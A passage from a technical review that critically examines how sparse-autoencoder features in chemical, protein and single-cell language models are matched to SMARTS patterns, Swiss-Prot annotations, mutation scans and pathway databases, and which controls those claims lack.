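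For toxicity, Cohen and colleagues trained classifiers on 3,742 molecules, 14 percent of which damage mitochondria. The classifier with SAE features reached an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.606, and the one with neurons reached 0.603; guessing would give about 0.14. Both classifiers used all their inputs, but only 19 of the 6,144 SAE features and 213 of the 768 neurons had statistically significant coefficients. Cohen and colleagues report these counts as the numbers of inputs each classifier needed, but they did not retrain the classifier on the 19 features alone.

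The count of 19 is oddly low, since about 307 of 6,144 irrelevant features should pass by chance at a 5 percent significance level. The test was probably unreliable because the classifier had more inputs than there were molecules. Kenneth and colleagues trained similar predictors on a different model and found that the information was spread across many features. Removing the three features with the largest coefficients did not significantly change performance, which fell clearly only when they removed 512 or more of the 3,072 features.

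One feature strongly activates for just three compounds, all of which act on the μ, κ and δ opioid receptors. Two of the compounds are close relatives, but the third has a different scaffold. In their most ambitious claim, Cohen and colleagues suggest that the feature captures something related to pharmacological behaviour beyond local structure. They note that the largest fragment common to all three compounds also occurs in 247 other molecules, so the fragment alone can't explain the feature.

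They found the feature with a search that favours such coincidences. For each feature, they took the molecules with strong activations, listed the biological targets they all shared, and kept the feature with the longest list. Adding molecules can shorten this list but never lengthen it, so features with very few strong activations have an advantage. Chemists also routinely test opioid compounds on all three receptors. The compound with the different scaffold and one of the two relatives come from papers that share two authors, so the two compounds may belong to the same line of chemical work.

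ChEMBL, the database they searched, also contains many known opioid compounds, and the feature misses almost all of them. The supplement lists the same feature, number 2201, among the top three for predicting mitochondrial toxicity, which suggests it also responds to other molecules. Three compounds picked in this way are a reason to test the feature on new opioids, but they don't show that the model represents opioid activity.

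### Reading groups from a whole layer

In *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) used probes instead of single features. Their NovoMolGen models generate molecules as text strings, one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of the string such as an atom symbol. For each of 10,000 molecules, they averaged the token embeddings in a middle layer, and they trained linear probes to detect ten common functional groups. One set of probes used all the neurons, and the other used all the features of a sparse autoencoder.

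The neuron probes had F1 scores between 0.952 and 0.993, and the SAE probes between 0.986 and 0.999. The SAE probes scored higher on seven of the ten functional groups, by at most 0.034, and lower on the other three, by at most 0.003. Balaji and colleagues call this a modest but consistent gain. The SAE probes had 16 times as many inputs as the neuron probes.

The result suggests that Cohen and colleagues' neurons carry more information about functional groups than their individual scores indicate. The best single neuron for ethers in SMI-TED scored 0.655, while all the neurons together in NovoMolGen scored 0.968. The models differ, but the gap probably arises because networks spread information about a functional group over many neurons, where a probe can easily find it. The experiment shows that the groups can be decoded, but not that any single SAE feature aligns with a group.

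It also lacks a random-weight control. An average over tokens roughly reflects which tokens the string contains, and token counts alone might predict quite well whether a molecule has a carbonyl group.

### Features that follow position in the string

Kenneth and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on five layers of MolFormer. Because MolFormer gives every token its own embedding, they could examine which atoms a feature fires on, not just which molecules. Their library contains nearly 5,000 SMARTS patterns of three kinds: single atoms, atoms in a particular setting (such as the positively charged nitrogen of a nitro group) and whole substructures.

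For each pattern, they shortlisted 64 features, tried seven cut-offs and kept the pairs with an F1 of at least 0.5. They then required the same minimum score on a second set of molecules to guard against chance matches. But they did not run an untrained model, and some patterns can be matched with little learning. Chlorine is a single token in SMILES, so a feature that only encodes the token's identity would match it perfectly.

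If MolFormer built up chemistry step by step, features for whole substructures should become more common in later layers. Features for atoms in a particular setting were prominent in layers 6 and 9, but features for substructures showed no clear trend. Kenneth and colleagues suggest that the model may learn the contexts of SMILES grammar but not all structural contexts.

The scoring rule used by Kenneth and colleagues may be partly responsible. It counts a substructure as found only if the feature fires on every atom in it. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (Varadi, Marosi and Antal, 2025) describes a feature in another model that fires almost exclusively on the second nitrogen of a urea group, once the model has read the whole group. Such a feature would fail as a urea detector under this rule.

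Many MolFormer features vary in strength with a token's position in the string. One feature in layer 1 responds to non-aromatic carbons and grows stronger towards the end of the string. A feature in layer 9 responds to double-bonded oxygens, but its activation falls steadily from the first such oxygen to the last, with a rank correlation of −0.98. That order comes from how the string is written and is not a property of the molecule. A low cut-off would hide this pattern and make the feature look like a detector for a chemical group.

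### Two spellings of one molecule

Rewriting a molecule's SMILES string is a better way than a match score to tell whether a feature detects a functional group or only the characters used to write it. Suppose one feature detects carboxylic acids and another detects the characters C(=O)O. Both activate on acetic acid written as CC(=O)O, but only the first should still activate when the same molecule is written as OC(C)=O.

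The correct result is also known exactly, because rewriting the string does not change the molecule. The test does not require an F1 threshold, and it works as well for nitrates as for hydroxyl groups. Choosing the best of thousands of features on canonical strings gives no advantage on the rewritten strings unless the chosen feature responds to the molecule itself.

A feature that detects hydroxyl groups should respond the same way to CCO and OCC, which are both SMILES strings for ethanol. This test is not sufficient, because a feature that is always on would also pass it, as would one that counts the letter O. Comparing ethanol with dimethyl ether (COC) can rule out both. COC has the same letters but no hydroxyl group, so a hydroxyl feature should respond to it differently.

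Kenneth and colleagues rewrote each of 20,000 molecules in up to five other valid spellings. They also made about 300,000 invalid strings by introducing errors, such as a missing parenthesis or an atom with too many bonds. For each string, they recorded the highest activation of every feature, which discards the order of the tokens. The valid rewritings changed these activations more than the errors did.

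The errors changed only a few tokens, whereas rewriting a string can move most of them. It is reasonable for a string with an error to stay close to the original, because a chemist would also recognise a molecule despite a missing parenthesis. But two correct spellings of the same molecule should not be far apart, and the distance between them suggests that many of the features depend on how the string is written. The rewritten strings also differed from MolFormer's training data, which contained only canonical strings.

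Varadi and colleagues measured the same effect layer by layer in a model trained to generate molecules. With their largest autoencoder, the features active for two spellings of the same molecule overlapped by 99 percent in the first layer and 22 percent in the last. With their smallest, the overlap fell from 94 to 60 percent. Some loss is unavoidable because this type of model reads from left to right, so when it reaches a given atom, it has processed different parts of the molecule in each spelling. Neither study reports the overlap between unrelated molecules, which would show how much of the molecule's identity the remaining 22 percent represents.

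Kenneth and colleagues propose training on several spellings of each molecule as a remedy. Sieben and Zimmermann (2026), in *Does Pretraining Teach Chemical Language Models Chemistry?*, tried this and found that different spellings still produced very different embeddings. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports that training on randomised spellings made a model's predictions more consistent. The two results are compatible because a predictor can learn to ignore the parts of an embedding that depend on spelling. Spelling can still affect predictions, however, and *Molecular notation can act as a shortcut in AI benchmark evaluation* (2025) warns that notation patterns in a dataset can influence benchmark scores.

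Sieben and Zimmermann also made small changes to the molecules themselves, such as replacing one atom, and trained a classifier to tell the edited molecules from the originals. The classifier did no better with embeddings from trained models than with those from an untrained copy. Most edits change the tokens in the string, and embeddings reflect that change even when the model's weights are random. As expected, the classifier failed with the untrained copy's embeddings when the edit moved a group to another position on a benzene ring and left the tokens the same.

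Training made standard descriptors easier to predict. A linear probe reached a median R² of 0.34 on the untrained model and 0.59 on a model trained to fill in missing tokens. But better predictions don't necessarily mean that a model has learned chemistry. When Sieben and Zimmermann trained the same network on English Wikipedia articles instead of molecules, it gained much of the benefit of molecular training on some tasks, including predicting activity against HIV. On two other tasks, some of the benefit appeared only after training on real SMILES strings.

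None of these studies reports the most direct test, which is to take a feature that matches a functional group on canonical strings and measure its F1 on rewritten strings using the same cut-off.

### What a changed molecule shows

When Cohen and colleagues set SMI-TED's carbonyl feature to zero, the decoded molecule had a five-carbon chain in place of its carbonyl group but was otherwise unchanged. Ablating an amine feature replaced the amine with a methyl group, and ablating a fluorine feature replaced fluorine with a methyl group, a hydroxyl group or another halogen.

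SMI-TED's decoder learned to rebuild molecules from embeddings, so its output depends on what the embedding contains. The carbonyl example shows that the decoder needed that part of the embedding to write the carbonyl group in this molecule, but not that the feature represents carbonyl groups in general. Removing any large enough part of an embedding may move it to that of a neighbouring molecule, which will differ from the original in some group. Even the best carbonyl feature barely beat the "always yes" rule in the table. The amine and fluorine examples are also ambiguous for another reason, since replacing an amine or a fluorine with a methyl group can amount to changing one letter of the string, N or F, to C.

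Cohen and colleagues also ran the ablation on a larger scale. They found 2,501 features active in a sample of 10,000 drug-like molecules, and ablating 749 of them produced a different valid molecule in at least some cases, while changing one neuron at a time never did. But they set the neurons to their average value and the features to zero, and a feature shifts many neurons at once. A fairer comparison would shift the embedding by the same distance in a random direction. They also don't report how often ablating the carbonyl feature removes a carbonyl group and nothing else, which they would need to do to support a claim about carbonyl groups.

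Decoding also tests only one use of the embedding. A network that predicts solubility from the same embedding might ignore the carbonyl feature. To find out, researchers would have to ablate the feature and check whether the predicted solubility changes.

Varadi and colleagues intervened on the number of further bonds the current atom can form, which their model needs in order to write the next bond. A linear probe recovered this number with 99 percent accuracy. Adding the probe's direction to the embedding made double and triple bonds more likely and single bonds less likely, as expected from chemistry, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The effect was small, about 5 percent in the odds of a triple bond at the strongest setting, and it rarely changed which bond the model chose.

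Disabling a component involved in grammar had a much larger effect. Varadi and colleagues switched off single attention heads, which let one token draw on information from others. When they removed one head involved in closing rings, only 25 percent of the generated strings were valid, compared with 90 percent when they removed heads at random.

Kenneth and colleagues intervened on MolFormer's position features by feeding the model a rewritten string while setting those features in layers 1, 3 and 6 to their values for the canonical string. The number of other features that still differed strongly fell to one in layer 9 and to zero in layer 12. This is good evidence that later layers use the position features, although copying the same number of other features would have been a useful control. Setting the position features in layer 1 alone made layer 3 differ more, so their influence on later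 layers is not simple.

Balaji and colleagues' results give another reason not to assume that a model uses all the information a probe can extract from it. Their probes for properties relevant to drug design improved steadily with model size, from an average R² of 0.57 at 0.5 million parameters to 0.78 at 1 billion. But when they fine-tuned the models to design molecules for 22 tasks, the total score rose only from 16.45 at 5 million parameters to 16.68 at 1 billion. They attribute the plateau to the training data, the training objective and the benchmarks, on which a small model can already do well if it proposes valid and varied molecules.

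## Protein language models checked against Swiss-Prot

Biologists have no equivalent of a SMARTS pattern for most parts of a protein. They use experiments, or comparison with a related protein, to learn which amino acids bind a metal ion or take part in a reaction. They record the results in a database, which may be incomplete.

### Sequences and their annotations

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, and most proteins fold into a specific shape. Biologists call each position in the chain a *residue* and write each of the 20 common amino acids as a letter. For example, the chain from which human cells make insulin starts with MALWMRLLPLLA.

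Most of the studies below use ESM-2, a protein language model trained to predict hidden residues, about 15 percent of each sequence. The training data contain no structures or functions, but both affect how sequences evolve. A residue that holds a zinc ion in place rarely changes, because most changes would ruin the protein. Two residues that touch in the folded protein often change together. A model that predicts hidden residues well could therefore represent binding sites or folds without being given labels for them.

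Swiss-Prot is the part of the UniProt protein database that experts have reviewed. An entry lists which residues of a protein form its active site, bind other molecules or belong to a known region. An annotation can cover a single residue or a whole *domain*, a section of the chain that folds and often works as a unit and can be hundreds of residues long. Curators base some annotations on experiments with the protein itself and transfer many others from proteins with similar sequences. ESM-2 also works from sequences, so when one of its features matches a transferred label, the match may reflect only sequence similarity.

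### How InterPLM scores a feature

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, studied the smallest version of ESM-2, which has six layers and gives each residue 320 numbers per layer. They ran 5 million proteins through it and trained a sparse autoencoder with 10,240 features on each layer. Their autoencoders have no fixed limit on the number of active features. Training instead minimises

(squared reconstruction error) + λ · (sum of all activations),

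so each feature has a cost whenever it is active, and λ sets how high the cost is.

Activations from such an autoencoder have no natural scale, because doubling a feature's activation and halving its decoder weights leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Simon and Zou therefore divided each feature's activations by their highest value across 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins, which scales them to between 0 and 1. They then tried five cut-offs from 0 to 0.8 for counting a feature as active.

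The usual F1 score does not work well when labels are much coarser than features. One feature fires on just two residues in each tyrosine recombinase domain, and on nothing else in the test set. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is 0.011, since these domains are hundreds of residues long. Simon and Zou therefore count residues for precision and whole domains for recall:

precision = (active residues inside annotated domains) / (all active residues)

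recall = (annotated domains with at least one active residue) / (all annotated domains)

With this definition, the recombinase feature has a recall of 1. The change makes sense, but it weakens what a match means. A matching feature fires somewhere in most domains of a type and not too often elsewhere, but it doesn't have to mark where a domain begins or ends. A feature that finds every domain reaches an F1 of 0.5, the threshold for a match, even if two-thirds of its active residues lie outside the annotated domains.

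A feature can also hit a long domain by chance. One that fires on a random 1 percent of residues has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of hitting a 300-residue domain at least once. If such domains made up 20 percent of all residues, this useless feature would have an F1 of 0.33, compared with 0.02 under the usual definition. For a rare domain, its F1 would still be close to zero because its precision would be very low.

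Simon and Zou randomly split the 50,000 proteins into equal validation and test sets. They looked for features that matched any of 433 concepts in the validation set and counted only matches that also reached an F1 of 0.5 in the test set.

### Features, neurons and shuffled weights

The table shows the results for the layer with the most matches. The percentages follow from the counts.

| | SAE features | Single neurons | SAE features, shuffled weights |
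|---|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 10,240 | 320 | 10,240 |
| Units that match a concept | 2,548 | 46 | 0 |
| Share of units | 25% | 14% | 0% |
| Concepts matched | 143 | 15 | 0 |

Simon and Zou found that 2,548 autoencoder features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, compared with 46 neurons, and they take this gap as strong evidence that ESM-2 stores concepts in superposition. But the autoencoder has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. If we picked 320 features at random, the same as the number of neurons, we would expect about 80 to match a concept, which is less than twice the number of neurons that do.

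The cut-offs also favour the features over the neurons. Simon and Zou rescaled each neuron's values to run from 0 to 1 and counted only high values as active, so a neuron that signals a concept with a low value can't match it. The number of concepts matched, 143 for features against 15 for neurons, is more convincing than the number of matching units, although the larger number of candidate features raises both.

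For the random-weight control, Simon and Zou shuffled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices and trained new autoencoders on the result. Hundreds of the new features each matched a single type of amino acid, but none matched any of the 433 Swiss-Prot concepts. Detecting one amino acid was therefore not enough to match a concept. Without this control, a feature matched to disulfide bonds, which form between cysteines, might be suspected of detecting only cysteine.

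The control does not rule out features that match an annotation only by recognising related proteins. Swiss-Prot contains many families of proteins with a common ancestor and similar sequences, and a random split puts members of the same family in both halves. A feature that memorised a short stretch of sequence typical of one family would therefore pass. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) reduced this problem by grouping Swiss-Prot sequences at 30 percent identity and sampling at most one protein per group.

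### Families, functions and shapes

Features for particular protein families seem to be common. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also trained sparse autoencoders on ESM-2 and found family-specific features, as well as features for concepts ranging from single helices to entire domains. A feature that detects a family is useful for annotation because related proteins often have the same function, but it is weak evidence that the model represents the function itself.

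Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) compared features with the Gene Ontology in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. The Gene Ontology is a hierarchy of terms for proteins' functions, the processes they contribute to and their locations in the cell. One function term can cover proteins from different families. For instance, trypsin and subtilisin both cut other proteins using the same arrangement of three amino acids, but they have different folds and no known common ancestor. A feature for this type of reaction should fire on both enzymes, while a feature for a family should fire on only one. Such pairs could serve as the protein equivalent of rewritten SMILES strings for molecules, because the function is the same although the sequences are very different.

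Many features are narrower than a family or even a domain. Simon and Zou found three features in one cluster that each fire on a different part of the binding site in protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Setlur and colleagues found four features that share the database label for a similar domain but fire on separate helices and connecting stretches within it.

Setlur and colleagues described such features using the shape of the chain. For every residue, they took the surrounding 21 residues from a structure predicted by AlphaFold and calculated 44 numbers, such as how sharply the chain bends and how many distant residues lie nearby. They trained boosted decision trees to predict from these numbers where each feature is active. They called a feature annotated if the predictions were significantly better than with the active residues shuffled within each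 protein.

By this standard, shape accounts for 93 percent of the features in layer 4, but position along the chain, such as being among the first 20 residues, also accounts for 79 percent. The test is too easy because features tend to fire on consecutive residues and shuffling scatters them. For example, a feature might fire on 10 consecutive residues in a protein of 200, all within a labelled stretch of 20. Shuffling would reproduce this overlap about once in 120 billion tries. Moving the block of 10 to a random place in the chain, with the chain's ends joined into a loop, would reproduce it 5.5 percent of the time.

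Setlur and colleagues warn that statistical significance does not measure how well an annotation predicts, and they also report the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing scores about 0.01. On separate proteins, 82 percent of the features that shape "annotates" in layer 4 score below 0.3, and 6 percent score above 0.6. Shape therefore describes several hundred features in that layer well but most of the others poorly.

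### When an error may be a missing label

Simon and Zou noticed that some false positives looked like labels missing from Swiss-Prot. One feature activates on a single residue in the Nudix box, a short motif in enzymes that break down certain nucleotides. Every protein that activates it strongly has the Nudix label except one. They looked up that protein in InterPro, which combines annotations from many databases, and found a Nudix motif listed for it. They did the same kind of check on a protein that lacked the label for a peptidase S1 domain, which is found in trypsin.

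InterPro confirms that the protein contains the motif or domain, but not that the feature activates there. It also relies largely on sequence patterns, so its confirmation is not experimental evidence. Because the information already existed, the feature revealed an omission in Swiss-Prot rather than a new fact about the protein. A review on PREreview, a platform for reviews of preprints, raises the question of whether BLAST, the standard tool for finding similar sequences, would have led to the same label. If so, the Nudix feature is right about the protein but adds nothing to existing methods.

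A third proposal comes from a feature that fires on bacterial enzymes that transfer sugars. Most of these enzymes have no labelled binding sites. In one that does, the labelled residues are next to those where the feature fires, so Simon and Zou suggest binding sites at the corresponding places in the others. They have no outside confirmation for these sites and say that the proposals need further validation.

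Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, automated the search and identified at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by structure. The missing labels concern topology, the level of CATH that describes how helices and strands are arranged and connected. The method looks for proteins that have a recognisable structural motif but no corresponding label. According to Setlur and colleagues, it compares stretches of 100 residues from the proteins that activate a feature most strongly. It superimposes two stretches and calculates the root-mean-square distance between matching atoms:

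RMSD = √(mean of the squared distances)

A low RMSD is suitable evidence for a topology label because CATH defines topology by shape. It would be much weaker evidence for a function, since proteins with the same fold can do different jobs. The check is part of the automatic procedure, so the 491 proposals are based on structural matches, not new experiments on each protein.

Some labels are certainly missing. Hou et al. (2025) point out in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* that the main database of short motifs in complex organisms contained only about 350 of them in 2025. As with the gaps in the materials graph, it is difficult to tell a missing label from a mistaken activation. If researchers count every labelled activation as a success and every unlabelled one as a discovery, a feature's precision will be 100 percent whatever it responds to.

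Suppose a feature fires on 100 proteins and 60 of them have the expected label. A researcher picks the five most promising of the other 40 and confirms all five in another database. The true precision could then be anything from 65 to 100 percent, because nobody has checked the remaining 35. If the researcher instead draws 20 of the 40 at random and confirms 15, the best estimate is that 30 of the 40 should have the label, so the precision is about 90 percent. If the researcher had confirmed only one of the 20, the estimate would have been 62 percent, so the feature could have failed this test. Running the same check on similar proteins that do not activate the feature would show how often the database confirms the label even when the feature does not fire.

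The Nudix case is fairly persuasive even without such a sample, because the feature had a nearly perfect record before the exception. Proposals from a feature with an F1 of 0.5 deserve much less trust. Researchers could test such a feature by scoring it against an old release of Swiss-Prot, using it to list proteins that may be missing labels, and counting how many receive those labels in later releases.

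Setlur and colleagues applied the decision trees they had trained on Swiss-Prot, unchanged, to proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples. Most of these proteins have no annotations. In layer 4, 376 features, or 3.7 percent, had a median score above 0.5, so these features evidently respond to shapes that also occur outside the database. Silberg and colleagues found 615 features that consistently pick out similar structures in such proteins. Both results depend on predicted structures, which Setlur and colleagues note are less reliable for these proteins. When they compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental structures for seven Swiss-Prot proteins, the scores differed by at most 0.031.

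Descriptions written by a language model raise a similar problem, because a language model can write a plausible description of almost anything. Swiss-Prot concepts cover less than 20 percent of InterPLM's features across all layers, so Simon and Zou had Claude describe 1,200 features. They then gave Claude its descriptions along with database entries for other proteins, and asked it to predict how strongly each protein would activate the feature. The median correlation with the true values was 0.72. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) uses GPT-5 to write biological descriptions of all 16,384 features of an autoencoder for a 6-billion-parameter model. Having a description for every feature doesn't show how many features have a biological meaning unless each description is tested on new proteins.

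### Annotations used in training

Simon and Zou trained InterPLM's autoencoders without Swiss-Prot labels but used the labels to choose among them. They trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot on part of the validation set. In *ProtSAE*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) used annotations to shape the features themselves. They used the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 and 77,647 proteins whose Gene Ontology terms have experimental support, which avoids labels that curators transferred from similar sequences.

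ProtSAE reserves one feature for each chosen term. A predictor first estimates the probability p that the term applies, from the embedding x:

p = σ(w · (x − b) + c)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, b is the decoder's bias, and training on the annotations sets w and c. The reserved feature then uses the same direction w, multiplied by a positive number:

z = eʳ w · (x − b) + c′

If the predictor assigns the term a high probability, ProtSAE also raises z to at least the average activation of the ordinary features, so that the decoder uses it. Another part of the training objective favors directions that reflect logical relations between terms, for example that ion binding is a kind of binding.

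The formula for p is a linear probe, so a reserved feature is a probe's direction placed inside an autoencoder. If the feature matches its term on new proteins, the term can be decoded from ESM-2's embeddings. The match can't show that ESM-2 has a natural feature for the term, because Liu and colleagues reserved that feature for the term. An InterPLM feature that matches a label is stronger evidence of alignment, because the autoencoder could have divided the embedding in a completely different way.

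Liu and colleagues tested the features on proteins held out of training. This guards against memorising individual proteins, but the labels are still not independent, because the test uses the same kind of annotation that shaped the features. For 15 terms, ProtSAE's best features had clearly higher F1 scores than those of ordinary autoencoders, as expected, since only ProtSAE was trained with the labels. Comparing ProtSAE with a plain linear probe is more informative because the probe was also trained with them. The table gives averages for predicting Gene Ontology terms, and higher is better in each column.

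| Method | Best F-score over all cut-offs | Area under precision–recall curve | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK autoencoder, with probe | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on embeddings | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

The last column is the probability that a protein with the term ranks above one without it. ProtSAE does better than the probe on two measures and worse on one, so it keeps about as much information about the terms as a probe can extract.

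An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the best directions for reconstructing embeddings differ from the best directions for predicting Gene Ontology terms. Normally, reconstruction errors cannot change w. When Liu and colleagues removed this restriction, reconstruction improved slightly, but the features became much worse at predicting the terms.

ProtSAE can still provide independent evidence about what its labels leave out. Most of its Gene Ontology labels apply to a whole protein and do not identify which residues matter. Liu and colleagues show one protein in which the feature for sodium ion transport activates on the segments that cross the cell membrane, where transport takes place, even though the labels did not specify that location. A proper test would count how often this happens across many proteins and compare the feature with others that respond to membrane proteins.

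### Predicting the results of mutation scans

Laboratory experiments offer a reference that does not depend on annotations. In a *deep mutational scan*, researchers make thousands of variants of a protein, most differing from the original by one amino acid, and measure how well each works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) uses these scans to test features that were found without using scan data.

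The study trains sparse autoencoders on the embeddings of unmutated proteins and matches the features with annotations such as "kinase domain" or "ATP binding site". It then runs each variant through ESM-2 and counts the residues where an annotated feature is less active than in the original protein. Variants with more of these residues had lost more function in laboratory tests. In five scans of kinase activity, the drops in activation were concentrated in subdomain IX, where damage is known to impair kinases.

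Comparing features with laboratory measurements comes closer to testing the predictive claim than any match with Swiss-Prot does, because the annotations do not contain the measurements. It also avoids a circularity that *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) describes in clinical databases of genetic variants. Experts sometimes classify a variant partly from earlier computer predictions, and developers then use that classification to evaluate new predictors. However, the measurements can easily lose their independence if they are also used in training. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* describes autoencoders fine-tuned on a mutation scan of the enzyme α-amylase, so agreement between their features and that scan would be expected.

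The annotated features may nevertheless add little to what ESM-2 already predicts. ESM-2 can estimate the effect of a mutation without any autoencoder, by comparing the probabilities it gives to the new and the original amino acid:

score = log p(new) − log p(original)

A very negative score means that the new amino acid is unusual at that position. Such mutations often do damage, and they probably also disturb many features at once, annotated or not. If the kinase concept matters, the count for kinase features should predict loss of activity better than the same count for equally active features without annotations, and improve on ESM-2's own score.

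A mutation outside the active site can also stop a kinase from working by preventing it from folding. Some scans measure both the activity of each variant and the amount of it in the cell. A feature that represents kinase activity should predict the activity better than the amount.

The mutations also do not show that ESM-2 uses these features, because changing the input changes the network's other activations along with the features.

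### Changing a feature directly

Simon and Zou changed three features without changing the input sequence. The features fire on the amino acid glycine where it occurs at every third position, a pattern typical of collagen, the main protein in skin and tendons. Simon and Zou gave ESM-2 the sequence MGPP?PP, in which the question mark is a hidden residue three positions after the glycine (G). When they raised the three features at the glycine only, the predicted probability of another glycine at the hidden position increased. Raising three other features, which respond to glycine in general, affected only the position where they were raised.

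The comparison is a good test because both sets of features respond to glycine, but only one should continue the repeating pattern. Simon and Zou also added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back to the embedding, so the effect did not come from an imperfect reconstruction. A second sequence, MGEK?DK, gave similar results. However, the concept is a simple sequence pattern, and the PREreview review asks how steering would work for something like a kinase, where no single amino acid has to appear at a given position.

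Setlur and colleagues ablated features related to protein shape by setting them to zero, then measured the change in ESM-2's predictions of contacts, the pairs of residues that touch in the folded protein. For one feature linked to contacts between distant parts of the chain, they varied the strength of the ablation in 11 steps, and the predicted contacts changed steadily with it. They also ablated 200 features across 947 proteins, and many of these ablations changed the predicted contacts more than ablating control features that were active about as often. ESM-2 therefore uses at least some of the features when it predicts contacts. The evidence that the features describe real contacts comes instead from their match with protein structures.

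The full set of features a sparse autoencoder learns can also preserve the information needed to predict a protein's structure. ESMFold predicts structures using embeddings from ESM-2. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) replaced the embeddings from one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them. The predicted structures had an average RMSD of 3.2 Å from the experimental ones, almost the same as the 2.9 Å with the original embeddings from that layer. Removing the embeddings raised it to 15.1 Å. Because the test used all the features together, it does not identify which ones ESMFold needs.

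Other experiments steer a model to generate new proteins. Liu and colleagues hid half of the residues in proteins associated with seven Gene Ontology terms and had ESM-2 fill them in, with and without raising ProtSAE's feature for the relevant term. With the feature raised, the predicted structures of the new proteins more closely resembled those of natural proteins with the same term. In one case, they raised a feature for proteins that bind DNA and switch off genes. The new protein's predicted structure closely resembled that of a natural protein with that annotation, although their sequences were only 30 percent identical.

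These structures came from ESMFold, which relies on the same family of models that generated the sequences, so any error ESM-2 has learned about proteins could affect both the design and its evaluation. Similar structure also does not guarantee similar function. Hou et al. likewise steered features to make proteins more stable and evaluated the designs by computer. *Sparse Autoencoders for Low-N Protein Function Prediction and Design* (2025) connects steering more closely to experiments, because it chooses which features to change with a probe trained on a few laboratory measurements. To find out whether a protein designed by raising a "DNA-binding" feature binds DNA, researchers have to make the protein and test it, preferably alongside designs made by raising an unrelated feature by the same amount.

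## Single-cell models checked against pathway databases and gene-silencing experiments

Biologists have already done many of the experiments needed to check models of gene activity, whereas testing whether a designed protein works requires new ones. They have silenced about two thousand genes one at a time in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells, and measured how the other genes responded.

Single-cell RNA sequencing measures a gene's activity, or *expression*, by counting its RNA copies in each cell. Geneformer and scGPT are two widely used models trained on these counts. Geneformer receives a cell as a list of genes, ranked by how active each gene is compared with its usual level. It is trained to predict genes hidden from this list, as *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models* (2026) explains. scGPT receives each gene with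 its expression level and predicts hidden levels. According to *Transformers for single-cell RNA sequencing* (2026), the original Geneformer was trained on 27.4 million human cells and scGPT on 33 million normal human cells.

### Active together, or one regulating the other

A *transcription factor* is a protein that binds to DNA near its target genes and makes them more or less active. Suppose factor T switches on genes A and B. Across many cells, A and B then rise and fall together, which biologists call *co-expression*. A model can predict B from A about as well as from T, but silencing A leaves B unchanged, while silencing T lowers both. During training, the model can use any gene that helps predict the hidden gene's activity, so it can do well without distinguishing regulation from co-expression.

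Christina Theodoris, one of Geneformer's developers, credited the model with a "fundamental understanding of gene network dynamics" in an interview for *Current opinions on large cellular models* (2024). *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested whether the learned features of Geneformer and scGPT reflect gene regulation or only co-expression.

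### Matching features with pathways

Kendiukhov trained TopK autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, using the embedding of each gene in each cell. Each embedding can activate at most 32 features. Geneformer's 18 dictionaries have 4,608 features each, and 82,525 of the 82,944 total were active at least once in a test sample. scGPT's 12 dictionaries have 2,048 features each, and 24,527 of the 24,576 total were active.

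For each feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and compared them with gene sets from five databases. Gene Ontology, KEGG and Reactome group genes by biological process or pathway. STRING lists proteins that interact, and TRRUST lists transcription factors with their known targets.

The comparison used *Fisher's exact test*, which asks how often 20 genes drawn at random would overlap with the set at least as much. If the background contains N genes, K of them in the pathway, the probability of an overlap of k or more is

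P = Σ C(K,i) · C(N−K, 20−i) / C(N,20), summed over i from k to 20.

Suppose that three of a feature's 20 genes belong to a pathway of 200 genes. The result depends heavily on the background, as this invented example shows:

| | All human genes | Genes active in these cells |
|---|---|---|
| Genes in the background | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Pathway genes among them | 200 | 160 |
| Expected overlap | 0.2 | 0.8 |
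| Probability of three or more | 0.001 | 0.043 |

A feature can only fire on genes that appear in the input, so the second column uses the right background. Many well-studied pathways consist largely of genes that most cells use, so testing against all human genes makes an ordinary overlap look about 40 times rarer than it is. Kendiukhov also applied a false-discovery correction, which aims to keep the expected share of false matches below 5 percent. The correction accounts for the number of tests but can't fix probabilities calculated from the wrong background.

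Kendiukhov's methods section does not name the background, a common omission in the field. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, found that 95 percent of the analyses of this type they screened either lacked an appropriate background or did not describe one. The consequences can be serious. Bleazard, Lamb and Griffiths-Jones (2015), in *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis*, found that the standard test consistently produced significant pathways even for randomly picked microRNAs, small molecules that reduce the activity of many genes.

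In Kendiukhov's test, 52 percent of Geneformer's features and 31 percent of scGPT's received at least one annotation. There is no figure for an untrained copy of either model, but another study gives some idea of how easy the test is. In *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* (2026), about 64 percent of SAE features from the model AIDO.Cell received Gene Ontology annotations, but so did about 34 percent of the raw activations.

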